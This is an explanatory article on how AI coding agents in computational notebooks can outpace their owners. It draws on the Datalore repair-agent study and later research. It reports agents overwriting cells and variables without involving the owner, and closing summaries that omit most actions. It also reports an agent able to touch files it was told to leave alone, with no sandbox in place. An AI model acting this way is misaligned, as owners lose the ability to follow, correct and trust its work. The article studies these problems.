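# Keeping the user in control of AI coding agents in notebooks

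## What a notebook is and how an agent works inside one

A computational notebook is a document that combines text, runnable code and the results of that code. Scientists, data analysts and teachers use notebooks to load data, try something, look at the result and try again. The most widely used is Jupyter Notebook, which dates from 2013 and mostly runs Python code. AI coding agents now work in notebooks too. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it stops. In a notebook, an agent can write, change and run code faster than the notebook's owner can follow.

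Keeping a notebook's owner in control depends partly on buttons, prompts and records, but the difficulty begins with the notebook itself. The page a person reads can differ from the data in the computer's memory, and anyone who runs code can increase the difference.

### Cells, outputs and the kernel

A notebook is a column of boxes called cells, some holding prose and others code. According to Project Jupyter's official documentation, *The Jupyter Notebook*, when someone presses Shift-Enter in a code cell, the page sends the code to the kernel to run, and the output appears under the cell. The kernel is a process, separate from the page, that executes the cells and holds their variables (named values, such as a table or a trained model) in memory. It keeps running when the browser window closes, and a person who reopens the notebook reconnects to the same kernel. Other programs can connect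 to it too.

All the cells share this memory. The tenth cell can use a table that the first one loaded, so a person who wants a different chart can rerun the chart cell without repeating a slow download. Cells can run in any order. Jupyter numbers each cell when it runs, so a column that reads 1, 2, 7, 4 shows that someone went back and ran the third cell after the fourth. Restarting the kernel clears the memory and restarts the numbering.

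### A price rise that happens twice

Take a notebook with three cells. The first loads a table of products in which a lamp costs 100. The second raises every price by 10%:

`prices["amount"] = prices["amount"] * 1.10`

The third cell displays the table. The owner runs all three in order and sees the lamp at 110, then loses their place and runs the second cell again. The kernel multiplies the amount now in memory, 110, not the original amount, by 1.10 and stores 121, so the lamp has gone up by 21%. A third run would make it 133.10.

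Python reports no error, because multiplying 110 by 1.10 is valid. The code still reads as a 10% increase, and a colleague who checks it line by line will find nothing wrong. Programmers call this a silent defect, meaning an error that raises no exception (Python's term for a reported error) and leaves a plausible result. The only trace is in the cell numbers, which are now 1, 4, 3.

The 121 is an example of hidden state, meaning values in the kernel that can't be explained by reading the visible cells from top to bottom. *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates three ways to produce it: rerunning a cell, editing a cell after it has run, and deleting a cell. After an edit, the kernel keeps what the old code did, and after a deletion, the cell's variables stay in memory.

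A crash can have the same effect. When a cell fails halfway, the lines above the failure have already run, which can leave the kernel half-updated. Jupyter has no built-in way to roll the kernel back, according to *CRANE-LLM* (2026), which cites an earlier estimate that about 74% of real-world notebooks contain cells that could cause this problem. Suppose the price cell had a second line with a typo. The first line raises the prices, and the second crashes. The owner naturally corrects the typo and runs the cell again, which raises the prices a second time, so the lamp now costs 121.

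A cell's output can become stale because it shows the result from the last time the cell ran. The third cell has not run since the second price rise, so the page still displays 110 while the kernel holds 121. Jupyter does not mark an output as stale when something further up changes. Here the stale figure happens to be the one the owner wanted, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

Restarting the kernel and running every cell from the top fixes both problems, but it repeats every slow computation. It also doesn't correct a spreadsheet that the owner exported while the lamp's price was 121. Some notebook makers have instead changed how cells run. *Plainbook* (de Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues, 2026) describes a notebook that always runs a cell in the state left by the cell above it, so a second run of the price cell starts from 100 again and gives 110 again. The paper contrasts this with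 marimo, a Python notebook that works out which cells depend on which variables, reruns the dependent cells after a change, and removes a deleted cell's variables from memory.

### How often notebooks run again

Researchers have tested public notebooks mainly by rerunning them, and the published success rates are low. Pimentel and colleagues tried to rerun 863,878 Python notebooks from GitHub, the code-sharing site, in repositories created between 2013 and April 2018. Of these, 24.11% ran without errors and 4.03% reproduced the saved results. They ran the cells in the order recorded by the saved numbering, so the 24.11% is not a top-to-bottom success rate. For notebooks accompanying biomedical papers, *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) reports that 7.61% ran without errors and 5.56% produced identical results.

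More recent samples look no better. In *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) found that 18.5% of 42,546 notebooks ran from top to bottom. The notebooks came from GitHub repositories with at least four stars, a rough mark of popularity. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) tested 19 scientific notebooks and found that two were fully reproducible.

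These figures do not measure hidden state. In the sample that Nguyen and colleagues collected, 55.2% of all notebooks failed because a software package was missing and 10.7% because a file was. Only 0.9% (404 notebooks) stopped at an undefined name, the error to expect after someone deletes a cell or runs cells out of order, and the missing definition appeared later in the notebook in just five of those. Pimentel and colleagues had found undefined names in 14.53% of runs. Nguyen and colleagues attributed the difference to the many neglected notebooks in the older sample, though Pimentel and colleagues also suspected their own choice of running order. Missing data files were the main cause of failure among the 19 scientific notebooks. A test that looks only for errors would also miss the problem in the lamp notebook, which runs from top to bottom without an error and gives 110.

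The numbering beside the cells is better evidence. Among notebooks whose running order they could reconstruct, Pimentel and colleagues found cells run out of order in 36.36% and at least one gap in the numbering in 76.90%. They treat a gap as no more than a sign of possible hidden state, because rerunning a cell that only draws a chart also leaves a gap and does no harm. So nobody has a good figure for how many notebooks hold wrong values at a given moment, but the counts show that people very commonly work in a way that can produce them.

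### The agent loop

*Debug Smarter, Not Harder* (Grotov, Borzilov and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that repairs errors in Datalore, an online notebook service from the software company JetBrains. The agent's design is a plain example of the loop that notebook agents run.

The loop begins when a cell fails and the user clicks a button asking for help. The notebook sends the agent the error message, the number of the failing cell and the code in the notebook's cells, but not their outputs. The language model then chooses one action: create, edit or run a cell, or finish. The notebook carries out the action and returns any output from the cell, which is added to the history of the agent's actions. The model comments on the result of its last action, then chooses the next one. The loop ends when the model chooses to finish, or after 15 rounds or 15 minutes.

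An agent works in a loop because a kernel's memory is far too large to give to a model all at once. It looks for what it needs by running code. It might add a cell that prints a table's column names or lists the files on the disk, then use the output to decide what to change. Grotov, Titov and colleagues (2024) had proposed such an agent a little earlier in *Untangling Knots*. They argued that exploring through cells suits notebooks because people explore notebooks the same way. Their agent would take over only after an error, and only when the user asked.

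A single-action assistant, by contrast, makes one proposal per request and then waits. Datalore already had one that received the notebook's code and the number of the failing cell, reasoned about the cause in one pass, and wrote a corrected version of that cell. It could not run code to test a guess. The user has only one change to read with such a tool, whereas the agent may make a dozen without pausing between them, including some to cells that had nothing wrong with them.

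Suppose an agent is asked to fix the price cell with the typing mistake in its second line. The model receives the error and the code, corrects the typo and runs the cell again. This run raises no exception, and the model ends the task. Each step was sensible and the repair is correct, but the lamp now costs 121 because the crashed run had already raised the prices once. A more careful agent would reload the table first, but nothing in the loop requires this. An owner who accepted the same correction from a single-action assistant and ran the cell by hand would also get 121, but having run it once themselves, they would have some chance of remembering that.

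### How agents reach the live kernel in 2026

The Datalore agent was built into a notebook service. General coding agents, which people mostly use on ordinary program files, have worked less well in notebooks. JetBrains' *We Gave AI Agents a Live Jupyter Kernel in PyCharm*, which announced a new feature of the company's Python editor in August 2026, describes how they usually fail. The agent treats the notebook file as plain text and damages its format. It then runs the code in a separate process, and the loaded data and any trained model are lost when that process ends.

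The PyCharm feature lets the agent use the editor's own notebook controls to create, edit and read notebooks, run cells, inspect a running kernel, and start and stop the kernel. The agent writes Python into a cell and runs it, and the variables stay in memory for the next cell. During a long job, it waits for the cell to finish instead of repeatedly checking whether it has, and it reads only the lines of output added since it last read them.

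JetBrains compared the cost of working through the kernel with that of working through a shell (a command line that runs programs as separate processes) on twelve machine-learning tasks. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, using the kernel cost USD 59.09, about 12% less than the USD 67.06 for the shell. The kernel approach used twice as much input, 72.7 million tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) against 36.3 million. It was still cheaper because 98% of that input was text the provider had already stored from earlier requests and charged for at a much lower rate, compared with 82% for the shell.

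These are JetBrains' figures for its own product, and the company qualifies them. The shell was cheaper on short tasks and with the OpenAI models in the test. One of the twelve tasks let the agent see the test answers, and without that task the saving falls to 10%. The agents solved all twelve tasks by either route, so the test compares cost, not quality. No person was using the notebooks while the agents worked, so the test doesn't show whether an owner could have kept up.

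*AI Data Analysis* (2026) lists Snowflake, Hex, Deepnote, Posit and marimo among the other products that, like PyCharm, keep variables alive between an agent's steps. marimo's developers say they moved to this approach after a first version in which agents edited the notebook's file and queried the running notebook through a fixed set of tools. Those agents could change code but could not readily see the values it produced. In the second version, an agent runs Python directly in the kernel. It can try things in a scratchpad, where any variables it creates disappear afterwards, and then submit the steps worth keeping as cells. marimo checks each batch of cells before applying it and rejects the whole batch if, for example, two cells define the same name. It then reports whether each cell ran cleanly, failed, or broke because of a change further up. None of the checks marimo lists would stop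 the price cell, which defines no new name and only alters an existing table.

### Two parties, one set of variables

An agent in a live kernel can change the values in its owner's session, whereas one that runs its code in a separate process can ruin files but cannot reach those values. The marimo project describes the notebook as a shared canvas and advertises that agents "can do anything humans do in the notebook and more". Because the person and the agent change the same cells and variables, each can invalidate what the other is relying on, even if neither makes a mistake. For example, the owner may remember that the lamp costs 110, but the agent has since changed the price by rerunning a cell to test a repair. Or the agent may print the table and see 110, then base its next step on that price after the owner has changed it by rerunning the price cell.

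Stale outputs mislead an agent in the same way as a person, and perhaps more easily. The notebook's owner may remember that a chart was made before lunch, but an agent that opens the notebook and reads 110 under the third cell has no such memory and will probably take the number as current. Leaving out the outputs, as the Datalore agent's designers did, avoids this problem, but the code alone also implies 110. Even if the agent queried the kernel and got 121, it couldn't tell that this was wrong unless it also found out that the lamp started at 100.

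An agent can suffer less from hidden state than a person does, provided nobody else runs code in the same kernel. *I-PTC* (2026), which describes an agent working in a notebook-like environment, attributes this to the agent's history, which records every cell, output and error in the order in which it ran. A person may forget having run the price cell twice, but both runs are in the agent's history. If the notebook's owner also works in that kernel, the history is incomplete. Keeping track of a changing session also seems to be hard for models in its own right. *AI Data Analysis* cites a benchmark that tests this with 68 tasks spread over 2,225 turns, on which the best model scored 48.45%.

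People who share notebooks have met a milder form of the problem. One scientist interviewed for *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) had put a block of empty cells in the middle of a notebook to separate her work from a collaborator's. This keeps two people from editing the same text, but an agent in the same kernel could still change her variables, because code on both sides of the gap shares the same memory. Participants in the *IntentLint* (2026) study described coding agents that, without any such boundary, overwrote their code and changed functions and variables that other parts of the notebook depended on. They found this more disruptive than the clutter left by human colleagues, especially because they had to verify the AI's output.

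The owner and the agent also look at different things. *Point, Revise, Review* (2026) describes analysts as reasoning from visible results, such as a chart with an odd cluster in one corner, while agents operate on cells, dependencies and live values. When the software doesn't connect the two, the owner has to describe the cluster to the agent in words, then work out from the agent's written account what it did to the notebook.

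## The Datalore study: an agent that repaired errors in users' notebooks

In 2024, Grotov and colleagues at JetBrains tested the repair agent they had built for Datalore. They gave it to 16 of the company's employees and the older single-action assistant to another 16, then asked both groups for their opinions. The agent got higher ratings for repairing errors, but some comments said it was hard to follow and changed the notebook without involving its owner. The researchers drew from this "the general lesson of keeping the user in control". They presented the work that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, in the system demonstrations track. Their nine-page paper covers the user study only briefly because it also describes the agent's design and running cost.

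### What happened after a click

The agent ran on GPT-4-0613, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers chose it because, as of April 2024, it reliably produced function calls, which are replies in a fixed format that specify an action and its details so that software can carry it out.

When a cell failed, a "Fix with AI Agent" button appeared. Clicking it opened a panel on the right of the screen and started the agent's loop. In each round, the model wrote a comment, which the researchers call reflection, then took an action and read the output. The loop ended when the model chose the "Finish" action or reached the limit of 15 rounds or 15 minutes.

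The panel printed each action and the model's reason for it as the cells changed. It looked like a chat, but it showed the agent's exchanges with the notebook, which the user could only read.

### The agent's instructions

Several of the later complaints stem from the agent's written instructions and the actions available to it. Grotov and colleagues banned what they call hacks, changes that remove an error message without fixing the cause. Examples include deleting the failing cell, commenting out the faulty code so that Python skips it, and wrapping the code in a try-except block, which catches the error and carries on. The researchers read the logs of the agent's repairs and found no hacks.

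They also told the model to leave the code alone if it could, and to prefer running an existing cell to rewriting it. This makes sense in a notebook, because an error often means only that an earlier cell hasn't run yet. If an owner restarts the kernel and runs the chart cell first, the right repair is to run the cell that loads the data. But the rule doesn't protect the values in memory. In the lamp notebook, running the price cell unchanged does the damage.

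To find something out, the model had to create a cell, put code in it and run it. It could not delete cells, so any code it wrote to look at the data stayed in the notebook unless it later reused the cell for something else.

The model also had instructions not to change files outside the notebook, though it could look at them. Nothing enforced this restriction. The agent could run shell commands from a cell, and the researchers note that they had not built a secure sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what code can reach.

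### What a repair cost, and what counted as one

The researchers measured cost on recorded errors, with no users present. The errors came from over 100 hours of logs from a hackathon in which 20 people solved data science tasks. The logs included every cell that anyone added, ran or deleted, so the researchers could rebuild a notebook as it was when an error occurred and run the agent on it.

The agent most often needed a single step. Repairs longer than three steps were much rarer, and very few took more than five. The average repair cost $0.22, compared with $0.09 for the single-action assistant. Most of the difference came from input tokens. The agent used almost three times as many as the assistant because each round sends the model the whole history so far. Both used about the same number of output tokens.

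The two averages may not describe the same errors. According to the paper, the $0.09 came from real use of the assistant in Datalore, so some of the gap could reflect differences in notebook length. JetBrains' own account from March 2025, *Using AI Agents for Notebook Debugging*, attributes both figures to the hackathon records. The paper is more detailed and probably the one to follow.

JetBrains reports that the agent typically repaired an error in under a minute, whereas the people in the hackathon took 3.5 minutes on average and up to 20 minutes for complex errors. The agent did well on small, common mistakes, such as a wrong argument to a function in pandas, the main Python package for working with tables.

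All these figures depend on the researchers' definition of a solved error, which was that the failing cell ran without an exception once the agent had finished. The repair that leaves the lamp at 121 counts as a success under that definition. Reading the logs for hacks wouldn't have caught it either, because correcting a typo is a legitimate change. Grotov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how accurate the repairs were, and they warn that the agent may produce a fix that looks right but misses the cause.

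### The user study

Participants worked with a log file that combined feedback on an AI assistant from several services, each with its own format. They had to turn it into a table with four columns: an identifier, the service number, the time, and whether the feedback was positive. They then had to look for a pattern in the entries whose time read "unknown". The file contained various mistakes that would cause errors, so participants would have reason to call for help.

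The researchers designed the task to take 30 to 45 minutes. Participants did it unsupervised, whenever it suited them, and were told to stop after 45 minutes. Each person used only one of the two tools, and the researchers didn't mention the groups when recruiting.

Afterwards, everyone rated 16 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers averaged the answers in three groups and calculated a score on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire for rating software out of 100.

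| Measure | Agent | Single-action assistant | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error resolution (2 statements) | 4.03 | 3.41 | higher |
| Positive productivity (10 statements) | 4.08 | 4.10 | higher |
| Negative experience (4 statements) | 1.57 | 1.31 | lower |
| System Usability Scale | 72.7 | 72.8 | higher |

The agent's clearest advantage is in error resolution, where people rated how well the tool understood errors and whether it resolved them as expected. These ratings reflect what users believed, and they can't be checked against users' results because the paper doesn't report how many people finished the task, how long they took or whether their tables were correct.

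The positive statements, which range from finishing tasks more quickly to being willing to let the tool work on one's daily code and data, produced a tie. Grotov and colleagues pick out two of them, on mental effort and on confidence, and conclude that people relied on the agent more but found it mentally harder to deal with. The study measured mental effort with only that one statement. A dedicated questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index would have measured mental demand, time pressure and frustration separately, among other things.

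The agent scored worse on the negative statements, but both groups disagreed with them on average. The agent group's average of 1.57 falls between "strongly disagree" and "disagree", so these participants still rejected the suggestion that it was complex or cumbersome. The other two negative statements were about needing technical support and having a lot to learn. No statement covered control, speed or losing track. Based on the open comments, the researchers attribute the worse score to an overloaded interface and the novelty of working with a more independent tool.

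The usability scores are nearly identical. JetBrains wrote that users "slightly favored" the agent, which fits the error ratings but not the usability scores. The survey leaves out one of the scale's ten usual statements, the one about inconsistency, so the scores are better for comparing these two groups than for ranking Datalore against other software.

### How firm the ratings are

With 16 people in each group, a few unusual answers can noticeably move an average. The paper gives each average a margin, such as 4.03 ± 0.31, but doesn't define it. The margin seems to measure variation between statements rather than between people. For example, group averages of 4.25 and 3.81 on the two error statements would give 4.03 ± 0.31. If so, the paper doesn't show how much people within a group disagreed. It also reports no statistical test.

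Answers on a five-point scale often vary by about one point from person to person, so as a rough estimate, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.35 between two groups of 16. The gap of 0.62 in error resolution is about 1.75 times as large, a little short of the factor of two that researchers usually want before they rule out chance. The agent may well have been better at repairs, but this study doesn't establish that it was. The tie on usability is just as uncertain, because groups this small could easily hide a real difference of several points in either direction.

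All the participants also worked for the company that makes Datalore. They may have judged Datalore more kindly than outsiders would, or judged its interface more harshly because they build programming tools. Many notebook users are scientists or analysts with less programming experience, and the study doesn't show how they would have managed.

### What participants disliked

The evidence that the agent took too much control therefore comes mainly from the open comments. Grotov and colleagues report receiving many comments about the interface and publish six, in answer to a question about what people disliked or would improve. They do not say how many people raised each point or which group each comment came from, so we can't tell how common these problems were.

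The first complaint was that the text in the panel moved too quickly. One participant tried to follow the agent there, but "the texts fly quite fast", and the participant had to go back through the text or the notebook after the agent finished to work out what had happened. The reasons the agent gave for its actions were appropriate, though, according to the researchers.

The same participant said it wasn't always obvious which cell the agent had changed. Marking changed cells helps an owner check the work afterwards. Another participant wanted the interface to show more clearly which cell the agent was going to run, which would give the owner a chance to object beforehand.

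A third person complained that the AI had overwritten an entire cell. They wanted to restrict it to a selected passage so that it would leave code further up alone, but recognized that the cause of the error might lie outside the selection. In the same comment, they named two other AI features in Datalore, "Compose" and "Code with AI", but didn't mention the agent specifically. The single-action assistant also rewrote code in the cell it was repairing, so overwriting code isn't unique to agents.

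Leftover cells were another annoyance. One participant found a cell at the end of the notebook that only printed the first few lines of the log. The agent had created it to look at the data and had no action for deleting cells afterward.

In the most serious complaint, a participant wrote that everything was changing around them and that there seemed to be no protection "even for a cell you are now working on". An owner can read missed text later and delete a leftover cell, but if an agent rewrites a cell while its owner is typing in it, the owner may lose work or end up with an unintended mix of both edits.

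The two remaining points were requests for the agent to do more, at the user's direction. One participant wanted a place to type requests, so that the agent could help with more than errors. Another had often needed help when there was no red error message, because the code "just wasn't doing what I wanted".

JetBrains reported similar suggestions in 2025: slowing the conversation down, highlighting changes in the notebook, letting users interrupt the agent or alter its proposed actions, and making the agent available before an error occurs. Slowing the conversation down would only help with the first complaint, because the agent could still overwrite cells.

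The finding that most repairs took one step comes from the hackathon errors, so it may not apply to the people who complained of flying text. The paper gives no step counts for the user study, where the leftover cell shows that at least one person's agent took exploratory steps. Unlike the other tool, the agent ran code on its own, could make several changes in a row and could act on cells other than the failing one. A version that waited for a click before each action would have helped to show which of these differences people minded, but the study didn't include one.

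Later research suggests that the complaint is not limited to Datalore. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers working with a general coding agent outside notebooks. They stopped the agent early in 39% of the responses in which it took more than three actions, but in only 9% of the shorter ones. Part of the gap may arise because a longer response leaves more time to press stop. Still, the developers' comments were similar to those about Datalore. One was uncomfortable with edits they couldn't track, and another said the agent "took over" and left a mess.

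### Slow and too fast at once

The participant who wanted protection for the cell in use also called the agent slow. That complaint and the one about text flying past can both be true of the same repair.

In each round, the user waits while the model processes the instructions, the notebook's code and everything that has happened so far, then writes its comment and chooses an action. Nothing in the notebook changes during that time. Then, at nearly the same time, a new paragraph appears in the panel, a cell's code changes, and the cell runs and shows its output.

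Suppose a repair takes 48 seconds and has three rounds, each with 15 seconds of waiting and one second of change. The user watches a still page for 45 seconds, and all the changes to the notebook happen in the other three. If each explanation is 60 words long, an ordinary reader needs about 15 seconds to read it, so they finish just as the next one arrives, with no time to look at the cell. These numbers are invented, but the total is in line with the repair times that JetBrains reported.

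The participant said the slowness wouldn't be a problem "if you can work while it's thinking". But a user who edits another cell during the wait is looking elsewhere when the next change arrives, and may be typing in the cell the agent is about to rewrite. Timing alone can therefore make people lose track of an agent, though there are other reasons too. A faster model would address the complaint about slowness by shortening the waits, but it would also leave less time to read between changes.

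### What has changed since 2024

The model used in the study is now very old. OpenAI's *GPT-4* lists a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. The instructions, the notebook's code, the error message and the growing history all had to fit within that limit. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 tokens for the company's latest models, about 128 times as much. An agent can now run for far more rounds before it fills the window, so the user has more to follow.

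Repairs have become cheaper, too. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. Those prices and the ratios in the study imply that a $0.22 repair used roughly 6,500 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At OpenAI's current prices, the same amount of text would cost about 7 cents with the most capable model and under 2 cents with the everyday one. OpenAI also charges for the reasoning that current models write before answering, so a real repair would cost somewhat more. Even so, the agent's extra cost over the single-action assistant is no longer much of a reason to avoid agents.

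OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4-0613, so the study probably can no longer be repeated exactly. A current model would very likely produce better repairs, but it might not reduce complaints, because most were about when and where changes appeared in the notebook, which depends largely on the software around the model.

That software has improved, and some newer features closely match the 2024 comments. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has an experimental setting that keeps the cell an agent is running in view, and a pin that pauses this tracking. For small jobs, the owner can select code, ask for a change and see the proposed edit before accepting it. Jupyter AI, an extension that brings outside agents into Jupyter, lets people watch an agent's edits as they happen, and by default its agents ask permission before they write files or run commands.

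In Snowflake's *Agentic Notebook in CoCo Desktop*, each cell the agent writes has buttons to keep or undo it. The agent can check a value without leaving a cell behind, much as agents in marimo can use the scratchpad. An agent's edit may fail to apply if the cell has changed since the agent last read it. This gives some protection to a cell in use, though Snowflake describes it as a fault to troubleshoot and suggests having the agent read the cell again and retry.

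These descriptions come from the products' makers and don't include tests of whether owners find the agent easier to follow. Permission requests and proposed changes that wait for an answer give the owner time to read, but a setting that keeps the running cell in view only shows where the agent is.

Datalore now has a built-in assistant and also supports outside agents. According to JetBrains' *Use AI Assistant*, the built-in assistant still suggests changes and waits for approval. The notebook's owner sees each proposed change marked against the existing code and can accept it, accept and run it, or just copy it. For outside agents, JetBrains' *What's new* lists an "agent skill" for Datalore notebooks among the additions in version 2026.2.1, which *Datalore Releases*, a record kept by the software reseller ComponentSource, dates to June 2026. According to ComponentSource, the skill expanded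 in September from single notebooks to features of the whole workspace, with users granting access by category.

According to JetBrains' *Datalore agent skill* (2026), the notebook's owner gives the agent the notebook's address and a task, confirms its request for access, and then reviews the changes and results. The permission lasts seven days. The owner has nothing to do between confirming access and reviewing the results, unless the outside agent has its own approval prompts.

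## Why people lose track of a fast agent

When an agent acts faster than a person can understand each action, unread changes pile up. The Datalore participant who found that "the texts fly quite fast" was describing this problem.

### The backlog

A notebook's owner falls further behind with every action when understanding an action takes longer than the time between actions. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent acts every 10 seconds and the owner needs 25 seconds to understand each action. Fifteen actions finish in 150 seconds but need 375 seconds of reading. When the agent stops, an owner who has read the whole time has understood six actions and needs another 225 seconds to catch up. In general, the backlog after *n* actions is *n* × (*r* − *a*), where *r* is the reading time per action, *a* is the time between actions, and *r* is larger than *a*.

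If the agent slowed to one action every 25 seconds, the owner would still read for 375 seconds but would finish at about the same time as the agent. With a backlog, the owner loses the chance to step in early. If the third action contains a mistake, the owner finishes reading it at 75 seconds. By then the agent has completed seven actions, so four later ones may depend on the mistake. If the mistake is in the sixth action, nine later ones may depend on it. The notebook also changes while the owner reads, and the agent may already have rewritten the cell they are studying.

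A fast agent doesn't leave the user with a backlog when its actions need little or no reading. A list of the files in a folder takes a second to read. Someone who wants one rough chart for their own use can reasonably look at the chart and ignore the steps. Short jobs don't create much of a backlog either, and most of the Datalore agent's repairs in the hackathon test took a single step.

Good summaries would help too, since one paragraph can explain ten actions, but agents' closing summaries leave a lot out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analyzed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, and found that the agent's final message mentioned about one action in eleven. They compared only that message with the log of the whole session, so actions the agent had reported only in earlier messages counted as missing.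 Many of the missing actions were probably trivial, but an owner who reads only the final message can't tell whether they were.

The estimate can also be too low, because it assumes the user reads each action separately. The second run of the price cell in the lamp notebook looks exactly like the first. It takes a moment to read, but only someone who remembers the first run can see that the second is wrong.

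### Where the load comes from

The 25 seconds in the example include several kinds of mental work. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, starts from the idea that people can process only a limited amount at once. *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) argues that experts differ from novices mainly in their schemas, the organized knowledge that lets someone recognize a type of problem and know what to do. People who solve a problem by working backwards from the goal use so much of their capacity on the search that they have little left for acquiring schemas, so they may reach the answer but learn almost nothing.

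Cognitive overload happens when following and checking an agent's work demands more attention than the user has. Cognitive load theory is about learning, but the same limit on attention applies to a user trying to follow an agent.

One reason people lose track of an agent is that they have to look in two places. The agent typically explains its work in a chat panel and carries it out in the cells, so the user has to match each explanation to a change. Diagrams with separate captions create the same problem for learners. Designers of teaching materials usually advise putting the words inside the diagram, so that the learner doesn't have to hold one in mind while searching the other.

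White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured the mental load of reading code with a chat assistant. Twenty computer science students read six short pieces of Java code, three with Google's Gemini open in a browser and three without. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button on one finger in response. People respond more slowly when reading takes more of their attention. The students responded 11.2% more slowly with the assistant, even though the researchers excluded the periods when students were typing. The students' ratings of their workload did not change.

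Switching between chat and code can't be the whole explanation, because students were still about 7% slower during the quiz after each reading, when they no longer had the assistant. Perhaps those who had relied on its explanations still had more of the code to work out. Quiz scores were near the maximum either way, so we can't tell whether the extra load did any harm. The Java code also stayed the same while the students read it, whereas an agent may change code while its owner is reading it.

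When an agent changes the cell where the owner is working, the owner has to drop their line of thought, read the change, work out what happened and then find their way back. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes a similar problem when engineers must prompt an AI several times to get something usable. Each round adds context switching and mental fatigue. Those engineers can at least decide when to send the next prompt, whereas an agent rewriting cells interrupts the owner whenever it happens to reach the one they are working in.

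In a notebook, the user also has to work out what the kernel now holds, which ordinary program files mostly don't require. Suppose the price table is already loaded with the lamp at 100, and the agent runs the loading cell once and the price cell, which raises prices by 10%, twice. The lamp ends at 121 if the loading cell runs first, 110 if it runs between the two price rises, and 100 if it runs last, although the cells contain the same code in all three cases. To know the price, the user has to either trace the runs in order or inspect the value in the kernel, and they have to suspect that this value needs checking before they think to inspect it.

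Users also have to check reasoning they didn't do themselves. A person who writes a line of code usually knows why it is there and which alternatives they rejected, but a reader has to infer both. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), people who programmed without AI checked their work often and briefly as they went. When they had an AI to help, 16 handed the implementation to it, and 11 of those spent the checking stage reading the code to see whether it was good and followed the approach they had in mind.

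Reviewing an agent's work is harder to skip when the user is responsible for the result. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that AI had not eased their cognitive load, because "I need to look through the result line by line" and they were accountable for it.

### Out of the loop

Engineers faced a version of this problem in factories and aircraft long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Typically, the machine does the routine work and the operator is responsible for abnormal conditions. But operators stay in practice and keep track of the plant's state by doing the routine work.

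People who have been watching an automated system are worse at taking over when it fails, which researchers later named the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Part of the reason may be lost skill. The other part is that they understand the current situation poorly, because watching is more passive than doing and automation changes the feedback they receive.

Automation researchers had tended to assign a task either to the person or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined sharing a task between the two, which other researchers had discussed as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what was happening.

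The same thing can easily happen in a notebook. An owner who loads and cleans a table by hand learns things about it without trying, such as that it has 4,000 rows or that one column is half empty. When an agent does the job, the owner learns these things only by reading the outputs. If the agent then gives up on an error, the owner takes over a notebook in a state they have never seen. The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because a flight crew may have only seconds to respond, while a notebook's owner can usually stop the agent and take as long as they like.

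### Debugging needs a theory of the cause

Not having a clear picture of the notebook does the most harm during debugging. An error message shows where the code stopped, which may be far from the mistake that caused it. To find that mistake, a person needs a testable theory of the cause.

Suppose the lamp shop starts buying from a second supplier, whose file has prices with a decimal comma, such as 99,50. Python reads the column as text, and the price cell crashes because it can't multiply text by 1.10. An agent can fix the crash by converting the column to numbers and treating anything unreadable as missing. The cell now runs, but every price from the second supplier is gone. The average price at the bottom of the notebook still looks reasonable because it skips missing values.

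The agent has removed the error message but not its cause. The change is a normal step in cleaning data, and none of the hacks that Grotov and colleagues banned describes it. An owner with a theory would ask why a price column contains text. If the theory is that one supplier formats numbers differently, one line of code would show whether all the unreadable rows come from that supplier. An owner who only wants to remove the error message has no reason to check. This resembles working backwards from a goal, which cognitive load theory links to solving problems while learning little.

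Experiments suggest that relying on AI can leave people less able to do this kind of diagnosis. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reported on 52 programmers who did two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assisted group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

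The largest gap was on debugging questions. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted group learned to debug by resolving those errors. That is plausible, but they compared the groups by question type after the fact, and the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from AI use.

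Results seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants repeatedly asked it to troubleshoot or verify their code, much as someone uses a "Fix with AI Agent" button. They averaged 24% on the quiz and took 31 minutes, the worst result on both counts. Seven asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors, averaging 65% in 22 minutes. Two had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood, averaging 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the results may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

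Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant and predicted that agents would have a larger effect, because agents require even less of the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*, but they measured whether people understood their own code, not whether they had learned a library. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their files and showed each edit for them to accept or reject. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

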